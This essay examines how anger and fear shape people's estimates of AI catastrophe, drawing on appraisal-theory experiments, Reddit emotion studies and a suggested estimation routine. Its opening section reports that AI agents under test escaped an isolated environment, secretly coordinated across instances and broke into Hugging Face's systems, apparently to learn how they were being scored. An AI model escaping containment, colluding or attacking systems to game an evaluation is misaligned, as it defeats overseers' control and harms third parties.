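In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated computing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to an assessment by the research organisation METR, summarised in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, more than 1,200 agents that should have worked independently had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scoring them.

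Many of those who reacted blamed OpenAI's decisions. Dozens of public interest groups and academics asked Congress to investigate, arguing that the incident arose from the company's choices about the system and the test (FedScoop, *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*). On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry and called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing to test after it had detected rogue behaviour. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent separate questions (CNA, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*).

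At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley suggested that AI developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. The day before, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI for an injunction to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes both events.

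It is hard to tell from such reactions who was angry. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, made rather practical demands, though one might expect the most anger from his company. He asked OpenAI for full records of the incident and for $100 million of computing resources to strengthen cyber defences (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*).

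Hawley wrote that OpenAI knew about the rogue behaviour and let the tests continue, but MeriTalk points out that METR's assessment didn't establish when OpenAI became aware of it. This discrepancy is weak evidence that anger made Hawley blame OpenAI too quickly. He acknowledged that the assessment was limited and gave this as a reason to investigate, and a calm senator opening an inquiry would also state the accusation firmly.

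Unlike anger at a noisy campaigner, anger at OpenAI over the break-in is integral, because it comes from something that bears on the danger. Carry-over of certainty and control predicts that this anger lowers estimates of AI catastrophe, while event matching predicts that it raises them, at least for catastrophes with someone to blame. Hawley's letter went on to cite researchers' warnings about existential threats, which he used to bolster his inquiry, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). That may fit event matching, but the break-in is also evidence about the danger, so a person who learns that AI agents escaped their controls has some reason to raise their estimate, angry or not.

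In the terrorism survey, Americans who were angrier at a known culprit gave lower estimates of future harm, but they could trust the army to deal with the terrorists. Someone angry at OpenAI knows that OpenAI still runs its own tests, so their estimate may depend on whether they expect Congress or the courts to take control.

Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, shows how the theory's two central appraisals, certainty and control, can accompany a sense of danger. Branch calls the incident "a foreseeable governance failure" and says the company chose the system's capabilities, the conditions of the test, its objectives, and which safeguards to leave off. On this view, the break-in was predictable and caused by people, so it scores high on both appraisals. But seeing people in control of AI is reassuring only to someone who trusts them,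 and Branch concludes that voluntary safeguards are inadequate.

Anger at AI companies is also hard to interpret because their leaders warn about AI too. Amodei wrote that building AI too fast is "reckless". One person may be angry at Anthropic for building dangerous technology, and another because they think it is frightening the public. We should expect the first to give a high estimate of the risk and the second a low one, simply because of what they believe. A survey that asked only whether people were angry at AI companies would average their estimates together.

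### Anger at critics of the warnings

News reports of anger at the critics are harder to find. The closest example comes from a commentary newsletter. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) responded on 25 September to the claim that the warnings are a "psyop". Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting this claim from "less-than-pure" motives, but concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the message about AI risk and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

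AI safety researchers have an older dispute with researchers who study present harms such as discrimination, some of whom consider talk of extinction a distraction. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed a network of more than 6,000 papers and found that researchers mostly collaborate within their own field, with fragile links between the two. Because the analysis measures who works with whom, it doesn't show whether the two groups are angry with each other.

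The critics' manner, like the campaigner's, is not evidence about AI. A safety researcher might think there is a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. If a critic on a conference panel calls her a fraud and a journalist asks for her estimate ten minutes later, carry-over predicts that she will give a lower figure than she would have given that morning, one closer to the critic's view.

Most people would probably expect the opposite, that she would hold to her position and perhaps say 40 percent. Event matching could explain such a response, because a disaster that happened after complacent people had dismissed the warnings would be infuriating. Several explanations unrelated to appraisals could also account for it.

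### Other reasons why angry people might disagree

Group loyalty is one possible explanation for why anger and low risk estimates could occur together. Basu reports that Trump placed AI fears in the same category as the Russia investigation and climate change, which he also calls hoaxes. A loyal supporter might adopt both his hostility and his low estimate without either affecting the other. Party loyalty explains the reaction to the break-in less well, since ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate queries from Republicans and Democrats.

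People may also distrust the speaker. Sacks and Johnston both say that money lies behind the other side's message, and someone who believes either of them can reasonably give that message less weight without being angry. People in the public debate often explain away opponents' views this way. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions about AI risk, found six speakers on the pessimistic side who blamed complacency and denial for delays to AI safety. Of those who rejected talk of doom, one attributed it to status anxiety and another compared it to a new religion. These counts are too small to show which side does this more.

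A third possibility is what psychologists call *reactance*, in which a person who feels pressured to accept a conclusion may move away from it to assert their independence. Basu suggests that one attraction of Trump's story about AI is its familiar opponent, "an elite 'expert' class telling him no". That is a journalist's interpretation, and no study seems to have tested whether reactance affects estimates of AI catastrophe. The critics could also provoke reactance by telling worried people to calm down.

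The explanations make different predictions about how an angry person's estimate will compare with a calm person's after both have heard the same thing:

| Explanation | Anger at someone who warns | Anger at a critic of the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-over of certainty and control | Lower | Lower |
| Event matching, for a catastrophe with a culprit | Higher | Higher |
| Group loyalty | Lower | Higher |
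| Distrust of the speaker | Lower, but no lower than before the warning | Higher, but no higher than before the reassurance |
| Reactance | Lower, and lower than before the warning | Higher, and higher than before the reassurance |

We therefore can't learn much by studying only anger at people who warn of AI catastrophe, because four of the five explanations predict that it goes with low estimates. Comparing it with anger at their critics is more useful. If both kinds of anger lower estimates, that supports carry-over. If they have opposite effects, the cause is more likely to be loyalty, distrust or reactance.

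A researcher could make this comparison with recorded talks. Some participants would hear a speaker warn of AI catastrophe, and others would hear a speaker dismiss the danger. In half of the recordings, the speaker would first humiliate a technician over a faulty microphone. Before and after the talk, everyone would estimate the chance of catastrophe and the number of people who will die in floods this year. If anger at the speaker carries over to unrelated judgments, it should lower the flood estimates whichever talk people heard, whereas distrust of a rude speaker shouldn't affect them.

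To study anger at companies, a researcher could give all participants the same report of the Hugging Face break-in, then ask half to write about what in it makes them angry and the other half to summarise it. Everyone would then estimate the likelihood of two catastrophes, one that a company causes by ignoring warnings and one that nobody could have foreseen. Carry-over predicts that the angry group will give lower estimates for both, whereas matching predicts higher estimates for the first only. The angry group might still dwell on the more damning facts, so this design would only partly separate the effect of anger from the effect of the evidence.

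### What people write online

Online posts are the largest record of how people argue about AI, and researchers have used software to sort them by tone. The largest of these studies, *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit forums, dating from November 2022 to June 2026. Twenty-one of the forums exist to support, oppose or argue about AI, and the other four are for general discussion of it. A language model labelled a post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it was likely to make people leave the discussion.

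It labelled 30.0 percent of posts in the partisan forums as toxic, compared with 4.4 percent in the general ones. Toxic posts in the partisan forums often attacked people on the other side of the debate. In pro-AI forums, 67.2 percent of them attacked people who oppose AI, and in anti-AI forums, 46.5 percent attacked people who support it. In the general forums, 67.5 percent of toxic posts attacked AI systems and companies.

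Toxic posts made up 35.6 percent of posts in pro-AI forums and 29.1 percent in anti-AI forums, but individual forums varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. Big news did not make the average post more hostile either. When a new image generator set off a controversy about AI art in March 2025, the number of posts in the partisan forums rose by 141 percent, but the share of toxic posts hardly changed.

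Toxicity is a rough measure of anger, since it excludes furious but polite posts and includes contemptuous jokes. The rules also treat criticism of AI companies as non-toxic unless it is rude or insulting, so much of the anger at companies may go uncounted. The posts are seldom about catastrophe. r/AIDangers, the one forum named for AI's dangers, supplied 1,467 of the 64,776 partisan posts analysed, or about 2 percent. Most of the "anti-AI people" under attack were probably objecting to AI-generated art.

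Zhang and colleagues checked the software against human readers on 766 posts. It found 88 of the 112 posts that the readers called toxic, and wrongly flagged 32 others. Many of the misses involved sarcasm or contempt for AI-generated content, and 13 of the false alarms were posts that criticised AI products or companies in strong language. It confused the two sides in only 5 of the 88 posts. The analysis left out posts with no text beyond a title, which were about half of those in the partisan forums. This could matter because many jokes and insults are posted as pictures.

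In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) came closer to measuring fear and anger about catastrophe. They collected posts from r/AIDangers and from a forum for people who feel addicted to chatbots, sorted them by theme, and used an automatic classifier to score each post for several emotions. Fear was relatively high in a group of posts mostly about existential risk and losing control of AI. Anger was highest in a group about technical safety, platform failures, and ethics and policy, where fear was also high.

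This roughly fits appraisal theory, because it is easier to blame someone for a failed safeguard or a bad policy than for a future nobody can control. But a classifier scores words, and even a calm argument about extinction uses words such as "threat" and "risk", so posts about extinction might score high on fear whatever the writers felt. The sample size is also unclear, since the article gives a total of 2,428 posts but the numbers in its table of themes add up to 1,185.

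Other research gives reasons to doubt such scores. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a collection of Reddit posts about social groups, uses three emotion classifiers because the labels from any single one are noisy. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on more than a million posts whose writers had tagged their own moods. The classifiers made more mistakes on men's posts than on women's, with a small gap for posts tagged "angry" and a much larger one for those tagged "furious". If one AI forum has more men than another, this error alone could explain some of the difference in measured emotion.

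Smirnov and colleagues counted a mistake only when a classifier took a negative mood for a positive or neutral one, or the reverse, so labelling every angry post as fearful would not have counted as a mistake. Confusing the two is the most serious mistake for the appraisal-tendency account, which predicts that fear and anger have opposite effects. Smirnov and colleagues suspect that error rates would be higher for finer distinctions like this one.

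Simpler tools, which only sort text into positive and negative, have also performed poorly on discussions of AI. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) examined posts about an open letter that called for a pause in AI training. The software missed a change in the conversation that the researchers could see, so they coded keywords instead. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion of ChatGPT, several ready-made classifiers failed the researchers' checks. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracked Reddit posts about each AI company up to December 2025 and found that opinion of Anthropic was improving while negative posts about Google were becoming more common. Even if these trends are real, a negative post could express anger, fear or disappointment with a chatbot.

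None of these studies compared the emotion in a post with its author's risk estimate. That may be possible, because some people who discuss AI online state their "p(doom)", or probability of catastrophe. A researcher could find people who have posted several figures and check whether they gave lower ones when they sounded angry. Comparing each person's own figures would largely remove the influence of group loyalty and temperament, but not of news, which can change someone's mood and estimate on the same day.

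### How large could the effect be?

An invented example illustrates how large these effects could be. It uses *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds, because no shift on that scale can push a probability below 0 or above 100 percent. Suppose people's estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe have a standard deviation of 2 units of log-odds, and that fear raises an estimate by 0.2 standard deviations while anger lowers it by the same amount. Each emotion then moves the estimate by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units.

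Someone who would calmly say 10 percent starts at ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.20. Fear moves this to −1.80, which is about 14 percent, and anger moves it to −2.60, which is about 7 percent. The same shifts from other starting points are as follows:

| Calm estimate | When afraid | When angry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.5 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 10 percent | 14 percent | 7 percent |
| 50 percent | 60 percent | 40 percent |
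| 90 percent | 93 percent | 86 percent |

These numbers illustrate the theory and are not findings about AI. The figure for fear is reasonable, since the pooled experiments that induced fear imply that frightened and calm people's estimates differ by about 0.3 standard deviations. The figure for anger is larger than the evidence supports, because the same pooled results gave little sign that anger lowers estimates.

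The gap in the example between a frightened person's 14 percent and an angry person's 7 percent is small compared with existing disagreements. With a standard deviation of 2 units of log-odds, about two-thirds of people whose estimates centre on 10 percent would answer between 1.5 and 45 percent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a 2023 post in which the computer scientist Yann LeCun put the probability below 1 percent, whereas the middle answer from the Harvard audience before Soares's talk was 40–60 percent. The distance from 1 to 50 percent is 4.6 units of log-odds, about six times the 0.8 units between the frightened and angry estimates.

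Emotion would also explain little of the variation across a whole population. Even if half of all people were afraid and the other half angry, the shifts would contribute 0.4² = 0.16 to a total variance of 4, or 4 percent. If the share of people who are angry about AI rose by nine points, as it did among young Americans in Gallup's surveys, and the newly angry people had been calm before, the national average would fall by only 0.09 × 0.4 = 0.036 units, enough to turn 10 percent into about 9.7 percent.

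The example leaves out effects that build up over time. Years of anger could affect what a person reads and whom they trust, and so change their estimate by much more.

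## Experiments on reducing the influence of unrelated emotion

The driver and the patient could in principle correct their own answers by noticing that a parking space or a biopsy has nothing to do with AI and leaving the feeling out of the estimate. Psychologists have tested whether noticing helps, along with several other remedies. Most of these experiments measured life satisfaction, punishment or risk choices. The one study here that concerned risk estimates found that noticing doesn't always work.

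### Giving people another explanation for a mood

Schwarz and Clore ran the first of their 1983 experiments in a small, dark, soundproofed room. They told some students that the room had made previous participants feel depressed and tense, told others that it had made people elated, and told a third group nothing about the room. The students memorised short sequences of piano notes. Then, supposedly to fill the time before a memory test, they described happy or sad events in writing, a task meant to change their mood.

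Students who could blame the room for their sadness discounted it, while those who felt sad in a room that was supposed to cheer people up gave the feeling more weight than usual. According to *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, what students were told about the room made no difference to those in a good mood, perhaps because people look harder for the cause of a bad one. If the same is true of judgments about AI, someone whose good mood makes AI look safe may be harder to correct than someone whose bad mood makes it look dangerous.

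The experiment was small, with only about ten students for each of the six combinations of mood and explanation. The telephone survey about the weather, which had 84 participants, adds little support. The weather seems to have almost no effect on satisfaction, so a question about the weather would have almost no effect to remove.

Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), in *Subjective wellbeing*, report robust evidence that daily weather matters to wellbeing, yet Simonsohn cited their Australian analysis against the effect. Both they and Simonsohn can be right, because in so large a survey an effect can be reliably different from zero and still be tiny. The case for naming the source of a mood therefore rests more on the experiment with students in the soundproofed room.

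Those students wrongly accepted the room as the explanation for how they felt. Their sadness came from remembering something sad in their own lives, which has at least some bearing on how well their lives are going. The experiment shows that people discount a feeling when they have another explanation for it, whether or not the explanation is true. A person frightened by a good argument about AI could discount that fear in the same way, by blaming a bad night's sleep.

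### Anxious people who know why they are anxious

Yip and Côté (2013), in *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker*, tested whether people who are good at identifying what caused their emotions are less affected by unrelated ones. In the first experiment, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research on Emotion From Psychological Science*, they measured this ability, then told some participants that they would have to give a video-recorded speech and asked others to prepare a grocery list. Among those expecting to give a speech, participants with low ability took fewer risks than those with high ability.

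Yip and Côté measured this ability rather than assigning it, so the high scorers may have differed in other ways, such as being less nervous about speeches. The second experiment, on people's willingness to sign up for a flu clinic, is better evidence because the researchers themselves told participants that their anxiety was unrelated to the decision. According to innovations report's *Higher Emotional Intelligence leads to better decision-making*, low scorers could block the influence of their anxiety once they knew this.

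These experiments measured choices about risk, and it isn't obvious that the remedy improved those choices. If anxiety about a speech makes people more cautious, it should make them more willing to protect themselves against flu, so telling them to disregard the anxiety might reduce attendance at the clinic.

Gasper and Clore (1998), in *The persistent use of negative affect by anxious individuals to estimate risk*, found that people with high trait anxiety kept using their anxious feelings to estimate risk even after tracing them to an irrelevant source. They concluded that people more readily treat a feeling as informative when it fits their temperament. But tracing the source reduced the effect for everyone, anxious or not, when they thought the judgment should be based on facts rather than feelings.

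This result is compatible with the feelings-as-information model, because a habitually anxious person may know that the biopsy caused the fear and still think the fear is evidence about AI. People who ask "Why do I feel this way?" may therefore also need to ask "What facts is my estimate based on?"

### Having to justify a judgment

Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998), in *Sober Second Thought*, showed participants either a neutral video or one meant to make them angry. In what seemed to be a separate study, the participants then judged responsibility and set punishments in four fictional cases in which people had harmed others. Some expected to justify their decisions, while others were anonymous. Anger made participants consider fewer pieces of information, and the angrier they felt, the more they blamed and punished. Expecting to justify their decisions weakened that link and made their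 reasoning more complex.

The review *Emotions and Decision Making* reports that the accountable participants felt no less angry than the anonymous ones but paid more attention to information relevant to the case. People may therefore be able to reduce anger's influence on their judgments even when they can't stop being angry.

Accountability helps only under certain conditions. Dorison and colleagues (2020), in *Emotion in organizational judgment and decision making*, say that people think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their answer. If any of these conditions is missing, accountability may have no effect or even make people focus more on misleading information.

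People who discuss AI catastrophe in public rarely meet these conditions. Most already have an opinion and usually know what their audience thinks. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) predicted that people who know their audience's views and have not yet committed to a position will take the easy option and say what the audience finds acceptable. This gives a safety researcher a reason to raise an estimate when explaining it to worried colleagues, and an employee a reason to lower one when explaining it to a manager with a product to launch.

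### Anger at an offender who got away

According to the goal-attainment hypothesis, an emotion stops affecting other judgments once the problem behind it is resolved. Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Rage and reason*, tested this with 133 students, most of whom watched a film scene of a man beating up a helpless teenager. Before watching, some viewers learned that the man had been appropriately punished, some that he had escaped punishment on a technicality, and some nothing about his fate. A control group did not see the film.

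The students then judged people in the same four cases that the 1998 experiment had used. In one, a parking attendant leaves a car with a faulty brake at the top of a hill, and it rolls down and breaks someone's bones. The researchers checked whether angrier students were more punitive:

| What students knew about the attacker | Students | Variation in punitiveness that anger accounted for |
|---|---|---|
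| He escaped punishment | 29 | 51 percent |
| He received an appropriate punishment | 27 | 3 percent |
| Nothing | 50 | 1 percent |
| No film | 27 | 0 percent |

The first figure corresponds to a correlation of about .71, which is very high. The three groups that saw the film were about equally angry, so differences in anger can't explain the result. On the feelings-as-information model, anger should have affected all three groups' judgments of the later cases, unless they thought it irrelevant.

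But the experiment doesn't quite show that resolving a problem *stops* an emotion from carrying over. The students knew the attacker's fate before they saw the film, so nobody had unresolved anger that was later resolved. The students who knew nothing about his fate also pose a problem for the hypothesis, because their anger didn't carry over either, even though the attacker was still free as far as they knew. Anger may carry over only after people hear of an injustice, in which case the attacker's punishment had nothing to stop. Goldberg and colleagues suggest something similar, that people need an explicit reason before they turn anger into punishment.

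Students who heard about the technicality may also have decided that the courts are too lenient, and punished the next offender more harshly to compensate. Goldberg and colleagues reject this explanation because no student reported seeing a connection between the two parts of the session. The lack of such reports doesn't rule it out, since a belief can influence a person's judgment without them noticing.

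The same three researchers ran the 1998 and 1999 experiments using the same cases, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Both concern punishment. Anger gives people an obvious motive to punish but no comparable motive to give a low probability, so the remedies might work differently for probability estimates.

### Detachment, delay and some failures

Telling people to suppress an emotion generally doesn't work. According to *Emotions and Decision Making*, suppression changes what people show more than what they feel, and it impairs their memory of whatever provoked the emotion. Reappraisal, or changing how one thinks about the situation, works better. For example, a student who has failed an exam might remind themselves that it was only a test.

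Halperin and colleagues tested reappraisal with Jewish Israelis shortly before the Palestinians' bid for recognition by the United Nations. Dorison and colleagues describe the training, which took about 30 minutes. Participants looked at a picture chosen to anger them, tried to respond in a cold and detached way, and then practised on five more pictures. They later supported conciliatory policies more and aggressive policies less than an untrained group did, and the difference was still there five months later.

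That effect is remarkably durable for half an hour with six pictures, and a replication would be useful. The study is only loosely relevant to incidental emotion, because the participants' anger was about the conflict they were judging. The researchers also measured which policies participants supported, not how dangerous they thought anything was. Psychological distance of this kind may make people more conciliatory without making their estimates of danger more accurate.

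Waiting is easier than detachment. *Emotions and Decision Making* describes an experiment by Gneezy and Imas in which induced anger changed people's decisions immediately but not after a ten-minute delay. The review suggests that cases where a delay works may be rare, and mentions relatives who hold grudges for years. Waiting should help most when a feeling fades quickly, and less when someone is anxious most days.

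Several other plausible remedies have failed. Incidental emotions still affect people's choices when real money is at stake. In one experiment, incidental disgust made people get rid of their possessions even though the researchers had warned them about that effect. The review also expresses doubt that more facts help, since Americans paid close attention to terrorism in 2001 and the emotion induction still affected their estimates. This evidence is weaker because those emotions were largely integral.

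Another approach is to cancel one emotion with another. Sadness makes people impatient for money, and gratitude makes them more patient, although it can leave them more patient than people in a neutral mood. For estimates of AI risk, the equivalent would be to make frightened people angry before asking them. This would be a bad idea, because there is little evidence that anger lowers risk estimates.

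### An emotional origin does not make an estimate wrong

Suppose a horror film raises a group's average estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe from 10 to 14 percent. The film is not evidence about AI, so the group has made a mistake in reasoning, but its estimate may still have become more accurate. It would have if the true probability were 30 percent, but not if it were 1 percent. After the 11 September attacks, anger was associated with more accurate risk estimates only because almost everyone was overestimating the danger.

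People on every side of the AI debate tend to skip this step. A critic may say that worried people are just frightened, and a campaigner may say that unworried people are just irritated at being lectured. Even if one of them is right about the emotion, that only justifies removing the emotion's effect from the estimate. In the horror film example, the critic could argue for 10 percent instead of 14, but would need evidence about AI to argue for 1 percent. If someone's estimate rests only on a feeling, discovering this leaves them with no reason for their estimate, but it doesn't give them a reason for the opposite view.

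Integral fear is harder to assess because it may be a response to real evidence. In an interview with the Rotman School of Management, Côté says that anxiety caused by a decision itself can be useful information, since it may be a sign that caution is needed. Its usefulness depends on how often the person would feel it even if there were no danger. For example, someone might feel uneasy about 50 percent of dangerous technologies and 10 percent of harmless ones. Their unease multiplies the odds of danger by 50/10 = 5, so it should raise an estimate of 10 percent to about 36 percent. A more anxious person might feel uneasy about 80 percent of dangerous technologies and 60 percent of harmless ones. Their unease multiplies the odds by only 80/60, or about 1.3, so it should raise the same estimate to about 13 percent.

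By this reasoning, the people in Gasper and Clore's study who were most reluctant to stop using their anxiety as a guide have the least reason to rely on it. Likewise, if someone stays calm about nearly everything, their calm about AI is hardly evidence that AI is safe.

Nobody can fill in these percentages for catastrophes that have never happened. An engineer's bad feeling about a bridge may reflect years of seeing which bridges crack, but no one has had that kind of feedback on human extinction. Readers may also count the same evidence twice. If a report on AI agents escaping their controls has already raised a reader's estimate, the fear it provoked is not a reason to raise the estimate again.

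### A procedure for estimators

The experiments support a modest routine for someone who wants to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe:

1. Name the feeling and what caused it.
2. Write down the reasons for the estimate before choosing a number, as if for a well-informed stranger whose opinion is unknown.
3. Estimate again on another day, without looking at the first number.
4. Compare the two estimates and the reasons for them.

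| Step | Closest experiment described here | How it differed from estimating AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Name the feeling | Schwarz and Clore; Yip and Côté; Gasper and Clore | Researchers prompted the explanation, and only the last study concerned risk estimates |
| Write down reasons | Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock | Participants expected to justify themselves to other people, and they were setting punishments |
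| Estimate again | Gneezy and Imas | The delay was ten minutes, and the outcome was a decision |
| Compare | None | |

Experiments have tested the ideas behind the first three steps, but none has tested the whole routine or applied any part of it to AI.

The first step works best if the person also considers that the feeling might come from AI itself. Otherwise they may repeat the mistake of the students who blamed the room. If they find an unrelated cause, it is safer to estimate again from the written reasons than to subtract a fixed amount, because moods don't always push judgments the same way. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment in which people found funny film clips better after an unpleasant film than after a pleasant one.

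The written record also helps because people misremember their earlier estimates, as the participants in the terrorism survey did. If the estimate has changed but the recorded reasons haven't, something else caused the change. Someone who wrote 14 percent while waiting for a biopsy result and 10 percent a week after good news should probably prefer the 10. If they can't tell which mood was less relevant, they could average the two estimates to get 12 percent. The calmer estimate isn't always better, since a person may be calm because they have stopped thinking about the subject.

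A single comparison can detect only a large shift, because people's answers probably vary from day to day for no particular reason. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 units of log-odds, roughly the difference between 10 and 15 percent, and that fear raises an estimate by 0.4 units, as in the earlier illustration. The person would need about 25 frightened days and 25 calm ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

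*Emotions and Decision Making* argues that the best protection against bias is to avoid its source, and that changing how people face a decision takes less effort from them than constant self-monitoring. A pollster could therefore ask about AI before asking about crime or illness, and let people who have just had bad news answer another day.
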